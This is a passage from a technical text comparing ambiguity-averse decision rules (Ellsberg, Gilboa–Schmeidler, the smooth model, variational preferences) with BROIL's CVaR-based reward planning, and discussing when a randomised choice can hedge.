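where ρ is the player's confidence in the estimate. For the three-colour urn, the best estimate might be one third for each colour, and the set might include every possible mix of black and yellow. With ρ = 1/4, the bets have these scores:

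| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest in the set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $33 | $0 | $8 |
| Red or yellow | $67 | $33 | $42 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 | $67 |

The scores match both common preferences. If a sample of balls raises the player's confidence to 3/4, the score for black rises to $25 and the score for "red or yellow" rises to $58, so both preferences remain but are weaker.

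### Maxmin expected utility and the taste for hedging

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in print in 1989, put the worst case over probabilities on an axiomatic footing. Their explanation of the two-urn choices is that the player knows too little about Urn I to form a single prior, and so considers a set C of them. Being averse to uncertainty, the player values each bet f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

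V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s)), with the sum over all states s.

Here u is the utility of a result. If C contains only one prior, this is Savage's theory. If C contains every possible distribution, the lowest expected utility comes from putting all the probability on the worst state, and the rule is maximin. If C contains all mixes of black and yellow in the three-colour urn, the rule gives the same preferences as Ellsberg's rule.

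The uncertainty aversion axiom expresses a taste for hedging. Under this axiom, a person who is indifferent between f and g must like any mixture of the two at least as much as f. The mixture averages the results of f and g within each state. In the two-reward example, a fair coin between A and B returns 0.5 under both rewards, and a person who is indifferent between A and B must like this mixture at least as much as either one.

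Under Savage's theory, someone indifferent between A and B cannot prefer the coin to either. In the version Gilboa and Schmeidler start from, an independence axiom requires that mixing two bets with a third never changes their ranking. Mixing A and B each with B gives the coin and B, so this person must be indifferent between those too. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom so that it applies only when the third bet has the same result in every state, as C does. Such a bet provides no hedge, because it cannot offset a loss in one state with a gain in another. They prove that a person's choices satisfy this weaker axiom, uncertainty aversion and three standard conditions if and only if some utility function and some set of priors represent those choices in the form above.

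Hurwicz's criterion can violate uncertainty aversion even when it is very pessimistic. Suppose we add to the two-reward example a third reward under which A and B both return 0. A and B then each score 1 − η. The coin scores half as much, because it halves the best case without improving the worst.

With a set of priors, the gain from randomising can be large. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, describe a manager who must choose one of five projects, each with a high and a low possible value. The probabilities are uncertain, but their total deviation from the manager's estimates is limited. The best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million, while a random choice among three projects guarantees $1.48 million, because the limit prevents the probabilities from being at their worst for all three at once. The paper names project 5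 as the best single choice, but its figures imply that project 5 could be certain to lose $0.51 million. The $0.50 million guarantee belongs to project 1. Delage and colleagues also prove that for every ambiguity-averse risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition, some problem exists in which a random choice beats every deterministic one.

The statistician Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg's choices by averaging over the outcomes of a coin toss. Whether this averaging is legitimate is still disputed.

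### The smooth model and variational preferences

A rule based on the minimum takes account of only one prior at a time. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, instead give every prior π a probability μ(π) of being the right one. The value of a bet is

V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(expected utility of f under π), with the sum over all priors π.

The function φ is increasing. If it is linear, the two layers of probability reduce to one and the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it is concave, like the square root, a gain in expected utility under one prior counts for less than an equal loss under another, so the person dislikes bets whose expected utility varies from prior to prior. One of the paper's examples is a manager who consults several experts, each of whom gives a different probability that a venture will succeed. The manager has some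 idea of how credible each expert is.

The counterpart in reward planning is easy to find. Each candidate reward plays the part of an expert, the posterior gives its credibility, and the policy's return under that reward is the expected utility. The planner therefore maximises

Σ pᵢ φ(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of reward i. The returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so this is a concave optimisation problem over the same set of occupancy measures that BROIL uses, but in general it is no longer a linear programme.

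Klibanoff and colleagues show that maxmin expected utility is the limiting case of their smooth model as ambiguity aversion, measured by −φ″/φ′, goes to infinity. They criticise the maxmin rule because a wider set of priors can mean either that people know less or that they are more cautious. An economist therefore cannot tell how to change the set to study how more cautious people would behave with the same information. The smooth model represents the two separately, using μ for people's information and φ for their attitude to ambiguity.

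Variational preferences, from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the fixed set of priors with a cost:

V(f) = min over P of [expected utility of f under P + c(P)].

The function c is convex and never negative. One can think of an adversary who chooses P to minimise the decision maker's expected utility plus c(P). If c is 0 inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility over that set.

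Other costs produce other familiar rules. Suppose the cost of replacing the posterior p with q is θ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is θ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far q departs from p. Let q* be the distribution proportional to pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/θ). Substituting it into the formula shows that

Σ qᵢxᵢ + cost of q = −θ log Σ pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/θ) + θ × (relative entropy of q from q*).

Relative entropy is never negative, so the adversary's best choice is q = q* and the value of the policy is −θ log Σ pᵢ exp(−xᵢ/θ). This value ranks policies the same way as the smooth model with φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ). When θ is small, the penalty on the adversary's distortions is small, so the planner is cautious.

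An earlier paper by the same economists, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004), adds the mean–variance preferences of portfolio theory to the special cases. Liampas's variance penalty, from section 2, is a rule of this kind, and the theory explains why it went wrong when the penalty was large. If the cost is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ divided by 4k, the value of a policy is its mean return minus k times the variance, as long as no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2k). Beyond that point, the variance formula corresponds to negative probabilities. The action in section 2 that returned 1 or 0 and scored −24.5 with k = 100 is well beyond it, because the return of 1 exceeds the mean by 0.5 and the limit is 0.005. If the adversary can use only non-negative probabilities, the action scores 0.0025.

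### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

BROIL's objective at λ = 0 is the CVaR of the returns, which is an average over the worst part of a single distribution. It is also a lowest expected value over a set of distributions:

CVaR is the minimum of Σ qᵢxᵢ over all probability distributions q with qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / (1 − α) for every i.

The total is lowest when the reward under which the policy does worst gets as much weight as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights sum to 1. No other distribution in the set gives a lower total, because any other would move weight from a lower return to an equal or higher one. Each reward used has a weight equal to its posterior probability divided by 1 − α, except that only part of the last reward's probability may count. The weights sum to 1, so the probabilities counted sum to 1 − α. The total is therefore the average return over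 the worst (1 − α) share, which is the definition of CVaR.

We can check this with the five equally likely returns from the first section, −10, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At α = 0.7, the limit on each weight is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The worst distribution puts 2/3 on −10 and the remaining 1/3 on 1, which gives −6.3, as before.

The threshold σ in BROIL's linear programme also has a role in this picture. For any σ and any q in the set,

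Σ qᵢxᵢ = σ − Σ qᵢ(σ − xᵢ) ≥ σ − Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − xᵢ) / (1 − α).

The programme maximises the right-hand side over σ. Every σ gives a lower bound on the expected return under every distribution in the set, so the maximum is the highest such bound. The bound is exact when σ is the return at which the weights reach a total of 1.

BROIL at λ = 0 is therefore maxmin expected utility, with candidate rewards as the states, returns as the utilities, and the distributions that satisfy the limit as the set of priors. In the factory experiment of Brown and colleagues, there were 2,000 equally likely samples and α was 0.99, so no sample could have a weight above 0.0005/0.01, or 1/20. At α = 0, the limit on each reward's weight is its posterior probability, so the set contains only the posterior and the planner maximises the average return. When α reaches 0.9995, the limit for each of the 2,000 samples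 is 1, so all the weight can fall on a single sample and BROIL becomes the trajectory-wide planner of inverse reward design. The per-step planner is also a maximin planner, but over a larger set of rewards formed by combining samples.

This result is part of a wider pattern. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, explains that many risk measures have dual formulas that connect them with distributionally robust optimisation, which means planning for the worst distribution in a set. The method of Ruan and colleagues in section 3 also belongs to this field but, unlike BROIL's, their set can include rewards that never appeared in the sample. BROIL limits each reward's probability to 100 times its original value, so a reward that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

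For λ above 0, BROIL's objective has the form of Ellsberg's rule. The posterior is Ellsberg's best estimate, λ is his confidence ρ, and the CVaR set is his set of reasonable distributions. The objective is again a form of maxmin expected utility, with each reward's weight between λpᵢ and λpᵢ + (1 − λ)pᵢ/(1 − α). *Random ambiguity* (Lu, 2021) uses the same construction, a mixture of a fixed belief and a fixed set of beliefs, as an example of a set of priors.

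BROIL also avoids the confusion between information and attitude that Klibanoff and colleagues criticise. New demonstrations change the posterior, while a user who wants more caution changes α or λ. The set of priors depends on the posterior, α and λ, but we can always tell which of them changed it.

### How cautious each rule is

To compare the rules, suppose that R2 in the two-reward example has probability 0.1 and that only A and C are available. The average return of A is then 0.9, while C still returns 0.4.

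A maximin planner values A at 0 and takes C, however improbable R2 is. BROIL at λ = 0 and α = 0.95 gives the same result, because the worst 5 per cent of the distribution consists entirely of R2. At α = 0.8, R2 fills only half of the worst 20 per cent, so A is worth 0.5 and the planner takes it. In general, the weight on R2 can rise to 0.1/(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1, and A is worth 1 minus this weight. A and C are equally good when

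1 − 0.1/(1 − α) = 0.4,

so the planner switches from A to C at α = 5/6.

In the smooth model with φ(x) = √x, the average square root of A's return is 0.9. A certain return of 0.81 has the same square root, so A is worth 0.81 and the planner chooses it. How cautious the smooth model is depends on φ. With a ninth root instead, A is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the planner chooses C.

The table also shows how high the probability of R2 must be before each planner switches from A to C, and what each planner does in the original example, where the probabilities are equal and the planner can flip a coin. It shows BROIL at λ = 0.

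| Rule | Inputs | Value of A, and choice, when P(R2) = 0.1 | Takes C when P(R2) exceeds | Hedging between A and B at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | Posterior | 0.9, A | 0.6 | Indifferent to the coin |
| Maximin (inverse reward design, trajectory-wide) | List of candidate rewards | 0, C | 0 | Tosses the coin |
| Hurwicz, η = 0.5 | List of candidate rewards, η | 0.5, A | Never | Indifferent to the coin |
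| Maxmin expected utility (BROIL, α = 0.95) | Posterior, α | 0, C | 0.03 | Tosses the coin |
| Maxmin expected utility (BROIL, α = 0.8) | Posterior, α | 0.5, A | 0.12 | Tosses the coin |
| Smooth model, square root | Posterior, φ | 0.81, A | 0.37 | Tosses the coin |
| Variational, entropy cost with θ = 1 | Posterior, cost function | 0.84, A | 0.48 | Tosses the coin |

Unlike the other rules, maximin and Hurwicz do not use the posterior probabilities. A robot that follows either one behaves the same after one demonstration as after a hundred, unless the evidence eliminates a candidate reward function. Under the other rules, enough evidence against R2 makes the planner take A.

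The rules also treat good outcomes differently. If A's return under R1 rises from 1 to 1,000, BROIL at α = 0.95 and λ = 0 still chooses C, because R1 is outside the tail. Under the smooth planner, A's score rises with every increase in return, though at a diminishing rate. BROIL's insensitivity to gains outside the tail is a practical reason to set λ above 0. At λ = 0.1, the average return alone would add 90 to the score of the improved A.

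BROIL and the smooth planner also differ when they can mix A with C. BROIL gains nothing from mixing because, as section 4 explains, R2 is the worst case for A and for every mixture of A and C. The smooth planner with the square root takes A with probability 0.986 and C otherwise, for a value of 0.817 instead of 0.81. It values a small return under R2 highly because the square root is steep near zero. A smooth rule can therefore recommend slight randomisation in problems where BROIL would recommend none.

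### Missing probabilities and a full posterior

The formulas match, but the reasons behind them differ. Gilboa and Schmeidler use a set of priors because the player has too little information to settle on one. A BROIL planner has a single distribution, the posterior, and is cautious anyway. Ellsberg's account is closer to BROIL because it allows for a best estimate. His cautious player acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than that estimate implies, without expecting it to happen. However, the player does this only when the information behind the estimate is poor, while a BROIL planner with a fixed α does it however good the information is.

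Whether BROIL reproduces the preference for Urn II depends on what the planner treats as uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the planner thinks all 101 possible mixtures in Urn I are equally likely, and treats the mixture as the unknown state and the draw as part of the environment's chance. The expected payoff of a bet on Urn II is then $50 in every state, while that of a bet on Urn I ranges from $0 to $100 depending on the mixture, with a CVaR of about $25 at α = 0.5. The planner therefore prefers Urn II for either colour, as most people do. But if the planner treats the colour of the drawn ball as the unknown state, both urns give even odds of $0 or $100, and the preference disappears.

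BROIL takes the first approach, because the return it uses for each candidate reward is already an average over the randomness in the environment. It is therefore neutral towards that randomness but averse to uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a robot can either take an icy path, where it has a 10 per cent chance of slipping into lava, or cross an unfamiliar patch. Lava has a reward of −10 under every candidate. The patch has a reward of −10 under candidates with a total probability of 10 per cent, and 0 under the rest. Both routes have an average return of −1. At α = 0.9 and λ = 0, BROIL values the icy path at −1, because its return is −1 under every candidate, but values the unfamiliar patch at −10.

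There are reasons to treat them differently. The chance of slipping may come from thousands of measurements, while the posterior depends on a model of the demonstrator that is probably wrong in some respects. The robot may also face the patch repeatedly under the same true reward, and then the losses would accumulate, whereas slips would tend to average out. But if both probabilities are equally reliable and the robot chooses only once, it is hard to see why one route should be ten times as bad as the other.

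### The Bayesian objection

Ellsberg anticipated the simplest objection, that the cautious player counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate is supposed to include everything the player knows and so already gives them their proper weight. Ellsberg's player replies that the estimate rests on very little information, and that when the stakes are high it is sensible to prefer bets whose expected payoff does not depend much on which reasonable distribution is right.

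Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) extend the objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

The three-colour urn illustrates the problem with sunk costs. Suppose a player has drawn a ball and learns only that it is not yellow. The remaining choice is between red and black, and it no longer matters whether the bet would also have paid out on yellow. Before the draw, people commonly prefer red if the bet does not include yellow, and black if it does. A player who keeps to these preferences after the news lets a side bet on yellow that has already lost determine the choice. A player who ignores the side bet has to abandon one of the original plans.

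A similar example shows how BROIL could lead a planner to refuse free information about the reward. Suppose R1, R2 and a third reward, R3, are equally likely, and that A and C both return 1 under R3. With α = 1/3 and λ = 0, BROIL averages the worst two of the three returns. A returns 1, 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. C returns 0.4, 0.4 and 1, so it scores 0.4. The planner therefore plans to take A.

Suppose the designer offers to tell the planner whether R3 is the true reward. If it is, both actions return 1. If it is not, R1 and R2 are equally likely, and the same rule values A at 0.25 and C at 0.4, so the planner will take C. Before the planner hears the answer, accepting the offer is therefore equivalent to choosing C, with a score of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so a planner that evaluates the offer with its own objective will reject it. This is a serious drawback in a system that depends on asking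 people about the reward, as the methods in section 2 do.

The smooth model does not have this problem with information about the reward. Its objective is a sum with one term for each candidate reward, so whatever A and C both return under R3 cancels out of the comparison. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people obey expected utility when they bet on which prior is right. The planner behaves like a Bayesian with utility φ for each return, and free answers about the reward can't lower its expected score. It still departs from Savage's theory in how it combines this uncertainty with chance in the environment. Like BROIL, it treats the icy path and the unfamiliar patch differently, because φ applies only after the average over slips.

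For a single decision, even BROIL need not conflict with Savage's theory. By the minimax theorem, BROIL's set always contains a distribution under which its chosen policy has the highest average return. A Bayesian who held that distribution as a prior could make the same choice. The conflict appears only across several decisions, because the distribution that justifies the choice changes with the options available.

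*Economics and Philosophy* (2009) published the critique with several replies in a special issue. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to ambiguity, but argues that rational people under ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. On this view, robust choice depends on the context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency requirements. Aiming for robustness fits BROIL's stated purpose, but a planner that refuses answers is still at a practical disadvantage. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *Rejoinder*, acknowledge that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

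That admission matters for reward planning, where the posterior comes from a prior and a demonstrator model chosen for convenience. If the planner is cautious because this posterior may be wrong, the set of priors should reflect the ways it could be wrong, including rewards it leaves out and different values of the confidence parameter β. BROIL's limit is a fixed multiple of each posterior probability and has no direct connection with these errors. A user who trusts the posterior but dislikes bad returns can instead use a concave function of the return, which does not make the planner averse to learning about the reward.

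## Whether a coin toss can hedge: the order of averaging

In the two-reward example, BROIL assigns a fair coin toss between A and B a value of 0.5 and ranks it above C, which returns 0.4. BROIL averages over the toss before it applies CVaR. If the planner applies CVaR first, with the same risk level and probabilities, the coin toss is worth 0 and C ranks higher.

### Three orders of averaging

A planner that tosses a coin between A and B is uncertain about the toss as well as the reward. At α = 0.5, it can combine the two in these ways:

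- Reward by reward, which is BROIL's order. The planner averages over the toss under each reward and then takes CVaR across the rewards. Both averages are 0.5, so the coin is worth 0.5.
- Jointly. The planner treats each combination of toss and reward as a separate outcome. Two of the four equally likely combinations return 1 and two return 0, so the worst half averages 0.
- Action by action. The planner takes the CVaR of each action across the rewards and then averages over the toss. A and B each have a CVaR of 0, so the coin is worth 0.

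The joint result does not depend on the choice of CVaR. The coin returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and so does A by itself. Any measure that uses only the probabilities of the possible returns therefore gives the coin and A the same value.

The joint and action-by-action orders agree here, but not in general. Suppose B returns 0.2 under R1 instead of 0, and α is 0.75. The coin then averages 0.6 under R1 and 0.5 under R2. The four combinations return 1, 0, 0.2 and 1, and the worst quarter is the 0 alone, so the joint order gives a CVaR of 0. The CVaR of A is 0 and that of B is 0.2, so the action-by-action order gives 0.1.

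| Order | Coin, original example, α = 0.5 | Coin, B returns 0.2 under R1, α = 0.75 | C in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward by reward (BROIL) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Action by action | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Jointly | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

### What the adversary can change

Section 5 described CVaR as the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by shifting probability without raising any probability above 1/(1 − α) times its original value. The three orders differ in what the adversary may change.

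In BROIL's order, the adversary can change the probabilities of the rewards but can't make them depend on the toss. In the original example, the coin averages 0.5 under both rewards, so changing their probabilities makes no difference. In the action-by-action order, the adversary sees the toss first, so it makes R2 true whenever the coin selects A and R1 true whenever the coin selects B. In the joint order, it can also bias the coin. In the modified example, each combination of action and reward has a probability of one quarter, which the adversary can raise to 1, so it makes the coin always select A and R2 always true.

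Each of these adversaries can do everything the previous one can, so the coin's value in BROIL's order is at least its action-by-action value, which is at least its joint value. The action-by-action value is a weighted average of the single actions' values, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Therefore, only BROIL's order can make a toss better than every single action.

The right order depends on why the planner is cautious. If it is cautious because its posterior may be wrong, BROIL's order makes sense. The possible error is about the reward, while the planner knows the odds of its own coin and that the toss is independent of what the designer wants. A distribution in which the coin always picks the wrong action is therefore not a plausible correction to the posterior. If the planner trusts its posterior and only wants to avoid low returns, it should use the joint order, because a low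 return is just as bad when an unlucky toss contributes to it.

The adversary can also be a real opponent, as in the security games that Delage and colleagues mention, where a defender moves first and an attacker responds. The defender can gain by randomising if the attacker sees only the probabilities of the defender's decisions. An attacker who sees the decision itself is like the adversary in the action-by-action order.

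BROIL also averages over chance in the environment before it applies CVaR, so in section 5 it valued an icy path at −1 and an unfamiliar patch at −10, although each had a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. A planner that took CVaR jointly over slips and rewards would value both at −10. Similarly, Cheng and Jaimungal (2022), in *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, say that earlier work on risk-averse planning allowed random actions but evaluated them in an arguably risk-neutral manner. Their own risk measure also covers the randomness of the action. They give a condition under which deterministic actions are then optimal, and an example in which the agent still needs to randomise.

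### Risk measures that never reward a toss

Delage and colleagues study the joint order in general. In their notation, a risk measure ρ gives each uncertain payoff a number, and lower numbers are better. They consider measures that depend only on the probabilities of the possible payoffs, so that it makes no difference whether the uncertainty comes from a coin or from the project itself. Such a measure is randomisation-proof if, for any payoffs X and Y and any probability θ,

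ρ(X with probability θ, otherwise Y) ≥ min(ρ(X), ρ(Y)).

A toss among any number of options is then never better than the best of them, so a decision maker who uses such a measure can ignore random choices.

They prove that CVaR has this property, and one can see why from the threshold formula in section 1. For a fixed threshold σ, the expression

σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α)

is an average over outcomes, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the parts. CVaR is the maximum over σ. The mixture has to use one σ for both parts, whereas each part alone can use the σ that suits it best. The mixture's CVaR is therefore at most the weighted average of the two, and so at most the better one.

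A coin toss between two options can also have a worse CVaR than either option alone. Delage and colleagues give the example of a certain loss of 1 and a gamble that loses 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise loses nothing. At α = 0.5, both have a CVaR of −1, but a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of −1.25. The certain loss scores highest with a threshold of −1 and the gamble with a threshold of 0, but the coin toss needs a single threshold for both. The best one is −1, which lowers the gamble's score to −1.5.

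The result extends to all spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. BROIL's objective is one of them, because the mean is CVaR at α = 0. So if BROIL applied its objective to the joint distribution of toss and reward, it would never need to randomise, whatever the values of α and λ.

The general proof first replaces X and Y with payoffs that have the same probabilities as before but rise and fall together. A toss between the new payoffs has the same distribution as a toss between the old ones, so its risk is the same. Delage and colleagues show that under such a measure a toss is at least as risky as a blend, which pays θ times the new X plus (1 − θ) times the new Y. Since the new payoffs rise and fall together, neither can offset the other, and the risk of the blend is the weighted average of their risks. This average cannot be lower than the smaller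 of the two risks.

In the two-reward example, A and B each return 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the proof replaces B with a copy of A. Tossing a coin between A and its copy is the same as choosing A. This replacement loses the information that A and B fail under different rewards, which BROIL's hedge depends on.

Expected utility, value at risk and mean–variance preferences are also randomisation-proof, and so is the entropy-cost rule from section 5.

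A related theorem shows that a coin toss never helps if the risk measure is convex (roughly, if it rewards diversification) and every blend of two available options is also available. The shared budget from section 4 is an example. Splitting it equally between A and B gives a joint CVaR of 0.5, while tossing a coin between them still gives 0. Splitting the budget is therefore a hedge under every order of averaging, but tossing a coin is a hedge only under BROIL's order.

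### Measures that do reward a toss

Some well-known measures are not randomisation-proof. One is the mean semi-variance, which takes the average squared shortfall below the mean and subtracts the mean. Delage and colleagues apply it to their example of a manager with five projects, who this time knows that each project's high and low values, in millions of dollars, are equally likely.

| Choice, from best to worst | Risk (lower is better) | Mean | Low value | High value |
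|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 with 81%, project 4 with 19% | −0.69 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Fair coin between 1 and 3 | −0.59 | 1.12 | – | – |
| Project 2 | −0.53 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.79 |
| Project 1 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Project 3 | −0.15 | 1.73 | −0.05 | 3.50 |
| Project 4 | 1.13 | 2.65 | −0.10 | 5.39 |
| Project 5 | 3.30 | 3.06 | −0.51 | 6.62 |

The best single project is number 2, but tossing a fair coin to choose between projects 1 and 3 has a lower risk, even though each is worse than project 2 by itself. (The paper gives the coin toss a risk of −0.57 because it uses a mean of 1.225 for the mixture instead of 1.12.) The best choice overall is project 1 with probability 81 per cent and project 4 otherwise.

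This gain arises because the measure compares each outcome with the mean of the whole lottery. It does not depend on projects failing in different circumstances. The low value of project 4 is 2.75 below that project's own mean but only 1.02 below the mean of the best mixture. Squaring enlarges the difference, so the same loss counts for much less in the mixture.

Even a risk measure that satisfies the standard axioms for sensible measures can reward a coin toss. The mean semi-variance does not satisfy them, since it can rank one payoff below another that is never higher. The mean semi-deviation, which takes the square root of the semi-variance before combining it with the mean, does satisfy them when its weight is at most 1. In the paper's example, a toss still lowers the risk it assigns, though only from 1 to 0.99.

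### Why ambiguity changes the result

When the probabilities are themselves uncertain, Delage and colleagues apply the risk measure under each candidate distribution and take the worst result. They prove that any ambiguity-averse measure that meets some standard conditions must have this form. If the measure is also continuous, there is always some problem in which randomising helps, as noted in section 5.

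The proof constructs such a problem using an urn that contains balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 otherwise. Whatever colour the player names, every ball might have that colour, so in the worst case the player is certain to lose. If the player picks the colour at random, the chance of losing is 1/K whatever the urn contains. With enough colours, this is almost as good as a certain gain of $1, and because the measure is continuous, it gives the two almost the same value.

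How many colours the player needs depends on the measure. With CVaR, the random choice is worth −1, the same as any single colour, until K exceeds 1/(1 − α). Beyond that it is worth

1 − 2 / (K(1 − α)).

At α = 0.5, two colours are not enough, and three give a value of −0.33. At α = 0.95, the player needs more than 20 colours. The continuity condition rules out a player who counts only the worst possible outcome, because for that player a one-in-a-million chance of losing is as bad as losing for certain.

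BROIL has a known posterior and uses CVaR, yet it randomises. This is consistent with the results above because BROIL never takes the CVaR of the joint distribution. It first averages over the toss and then, through CVaR, takes the worst case over a set of distributions on the rewards. The theory therefore treats it as a case of ambiguity, with the mean as the inner risk measure. At α = 0.5, the adversary can give R2 any probability q between 0 and 1. The expected return is 1 − q for A and q for B, but 0.5 for the coin whatever q is. Two actions are enough for a gain because the inner measure is the mean. In the urn game, a player who applied CVaR to the toss as well would need at least three colours.

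### Raiffa's coin

Since 1961, when Raiffa published a comment on Ellsberg's urns, economists have argued about whether a coin toss can hedge. Raiffa suggested that a player betting on Urn I, where the ratio of red to black is unknown, could toss a fair coin to choose the colour. Whichever colour is drawn, the player has bet on it with probability one half, so the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, as in Urn II. On this argument, a player with a coin has no reason to pay extra for the urn with known odds.

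The argument also applies to the two-reward example, with A and B as the bets. But even if it succeeds, the coin removes only the ambiguity. It still leaves an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5 only to someone who is neutral towards known risks. Someone who values a return by its square root would score the coin at 0.5 and C at √0.4, or 0.63, and so would prefer C. BROIL is neutral towards known risks, so removing the ambiguity is enough to make the coin worth 0.5 under BROIL.

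Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, objects that the player faces the ambiguity again as soon as the coin has landed. Heads leaves the player with a bet on red from an urn with unknown contents, and tails with a bet on black from the same urn. Before the toss, the expected payoff is the same whichever colour is drawn, but the toss makes neither bet safer.

### Two kinds of mixture

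Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 framework makes this disagreement precise. It distinguishes states, whose probabilities are unknown, from lotteries, whose odds are known. An act assigns a lottery to each state, and a coin toss can mix two acts either before or after the state is known. In a lottery over acts, the coin is tossed first and determines which act the person holds. In a state-by-state mixture, the state is revealed first and the coin then determines the payoff. For A and B, the state-by-state mixture gives an even chance of 1 or 0 once the true reward is known.

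The reversal-of-order axiom requires people to be indifferent between the two kinds of mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, the taste for hedging described in section 5, concerns only state-by-state mixtures, so their theory supports a real coin toss between A and B only if reversal of order also holds. Many later papers use a simpler framework in which the two kinds of mixture are the same object, and so in effect assume the axiom without stating it.

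Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, show how much this assumption matters. Their player receives $10 if the coin shows heads and the ball is red, or if the coin shows tails and the ball is black. Suppose the player is cautious and values a plain bet on either colour at $3. If the ball's colour is settled before the coin, the player has an even chance of winning whichever colour it is, and values the bet at $5. If the coin is settled first, the player is left with a plain bet on red or on black, and so values the whole bet at $3.

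They also point out that the intuition behind hedging can favour or oppose this same bet, depending on how it is described. In one description, a coin toss selects between two ambiguous bets, one on red and one on black. In the other, a draw from the urn selects between two bets with known odds, one on heads and one on tails. An ambiguity-averse person should like the first arrangement, because it uses known odds to mix ambiguous bets, and dislike the second, because it adds an unknown urn to bets that did not need one. Monet and Vergopoulos find it difficult to give general arguments for either order of averaging and conclude that the right one depends on the application.

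Accepting reversal of order also has a drawback. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) contrasts it with statewise monotonicity, which requires that someone who prefers a to b and c to d also prefers a toss between a and c to a toss between b and d. No strictly ambiguity-averse person can satisfy both conditions. BROIL at α = 0.5 and λ = 0, for example, violates statewise monotonicity. It ranks C above both A and B, so it should rank C, which is the same as a toss between C and C, above a toss between A and B, but it ranks the toss between A and B higher.

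The smooth model from section 5 also leaves the order of averaging open. If φ is the square root, a planner that averages over the toss first values the coin at 0.5. A planner that evaluates each action first gets an average square root of 0.5 for both A and B. Since 0.5 is the square root of 0.25, the coin is worth 0.25 and C is better. *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, traces several apparent paradoxes of the smooth model to whether the randomisation comes before or after the ambiguous uncertainty.

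### "Ex ante" and "ex post"

These papers use "ex ante" and "ex post" differently. Saito calls a randomisation ex ante if it happens before the state is realised, and ex post if it happens afterwards. In their survey of the economic literature, Delage and colleagues call a randomisation ex ante if the person sees the result of the toss before deciding, and ex post if the person first commits to a plan that depends on a later toss.

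Suppose an agent commits to following a coin toss, tosses the coin, acts, and only then learns the true reward. Saito would call this ex ante randomisation because the toss comes before the state is resolved, while Delage and colleagues would call it ex post because the toss comes after the commitment. The claim that ex ante randomisation is useless can therefore refer to quite different situations.

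### Saito's compromise

Saito replaces reversal of order with a weaker axiom. One can compare two lotteries over acts state by state, using the odds of each payoff in each state, or result by result, replacing each act with the certain payoff that the person finds equally good. Reversal of order requires the person to be indifferent between the lotteries whenever the state-by-state comparison is a tie, while Saito's axiom requires it only when both comparisons are ties.

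For example, compare the coin toss between A and B with a toss between two other actions, one that returns 1 under both rewards and one that returns 0 under both. Under each reward, both tosses give an even chance of 1 or 0. Once the coin lands, however, the first toss leaves a person with an ambiguous action, while the second leaves them with an action whose return is known. An ambiguity-averse person may therefore prefer the second toss, but reversal of order rules out that preference.

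Together with versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, this leads to the value

V = δ × (lowest expected return over the priors, after averaging over the toss) + (1 − δ) × (average over the toss of each action's lowest expected return).

The first term uses BROIL's order and the second uses the action-by-action order. At δ = 1, reversal of order holds, and at δ = 0, the person gains nothing from tossing a coin. Saito also allows negative δ because experiments have found some people who dislike tossing.

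If the set of priors contains every distribution over R1 and R2, as it does for CVaR at α = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 for the coin and the second is 0. The coin is then worth 0.5δ, so it beats C only if δ is greater than 0.8.

### When nature fixes the probabilities

In Saito's formula, δ is simply part of a person's preferences. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, instead derive the effect of a toss from beliefs about how the unknown probabilities come about. The person believes that nature has already chosen a scenario, which is a set of priors, and will choose one prior from that set after the person moves. The value of a random choice is

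Within a scenario M, each outcome of the toss selects an action, which is scored by its lowest expected return over the priors q in M. Averaging these scores over the toss gives the scenario's value, and V is the lowest such value over all scenarios.

A coin toss can hedge against a minimum only if the minimum is taken before the toss, so it can hedge against the outer minimum but not the inner one.

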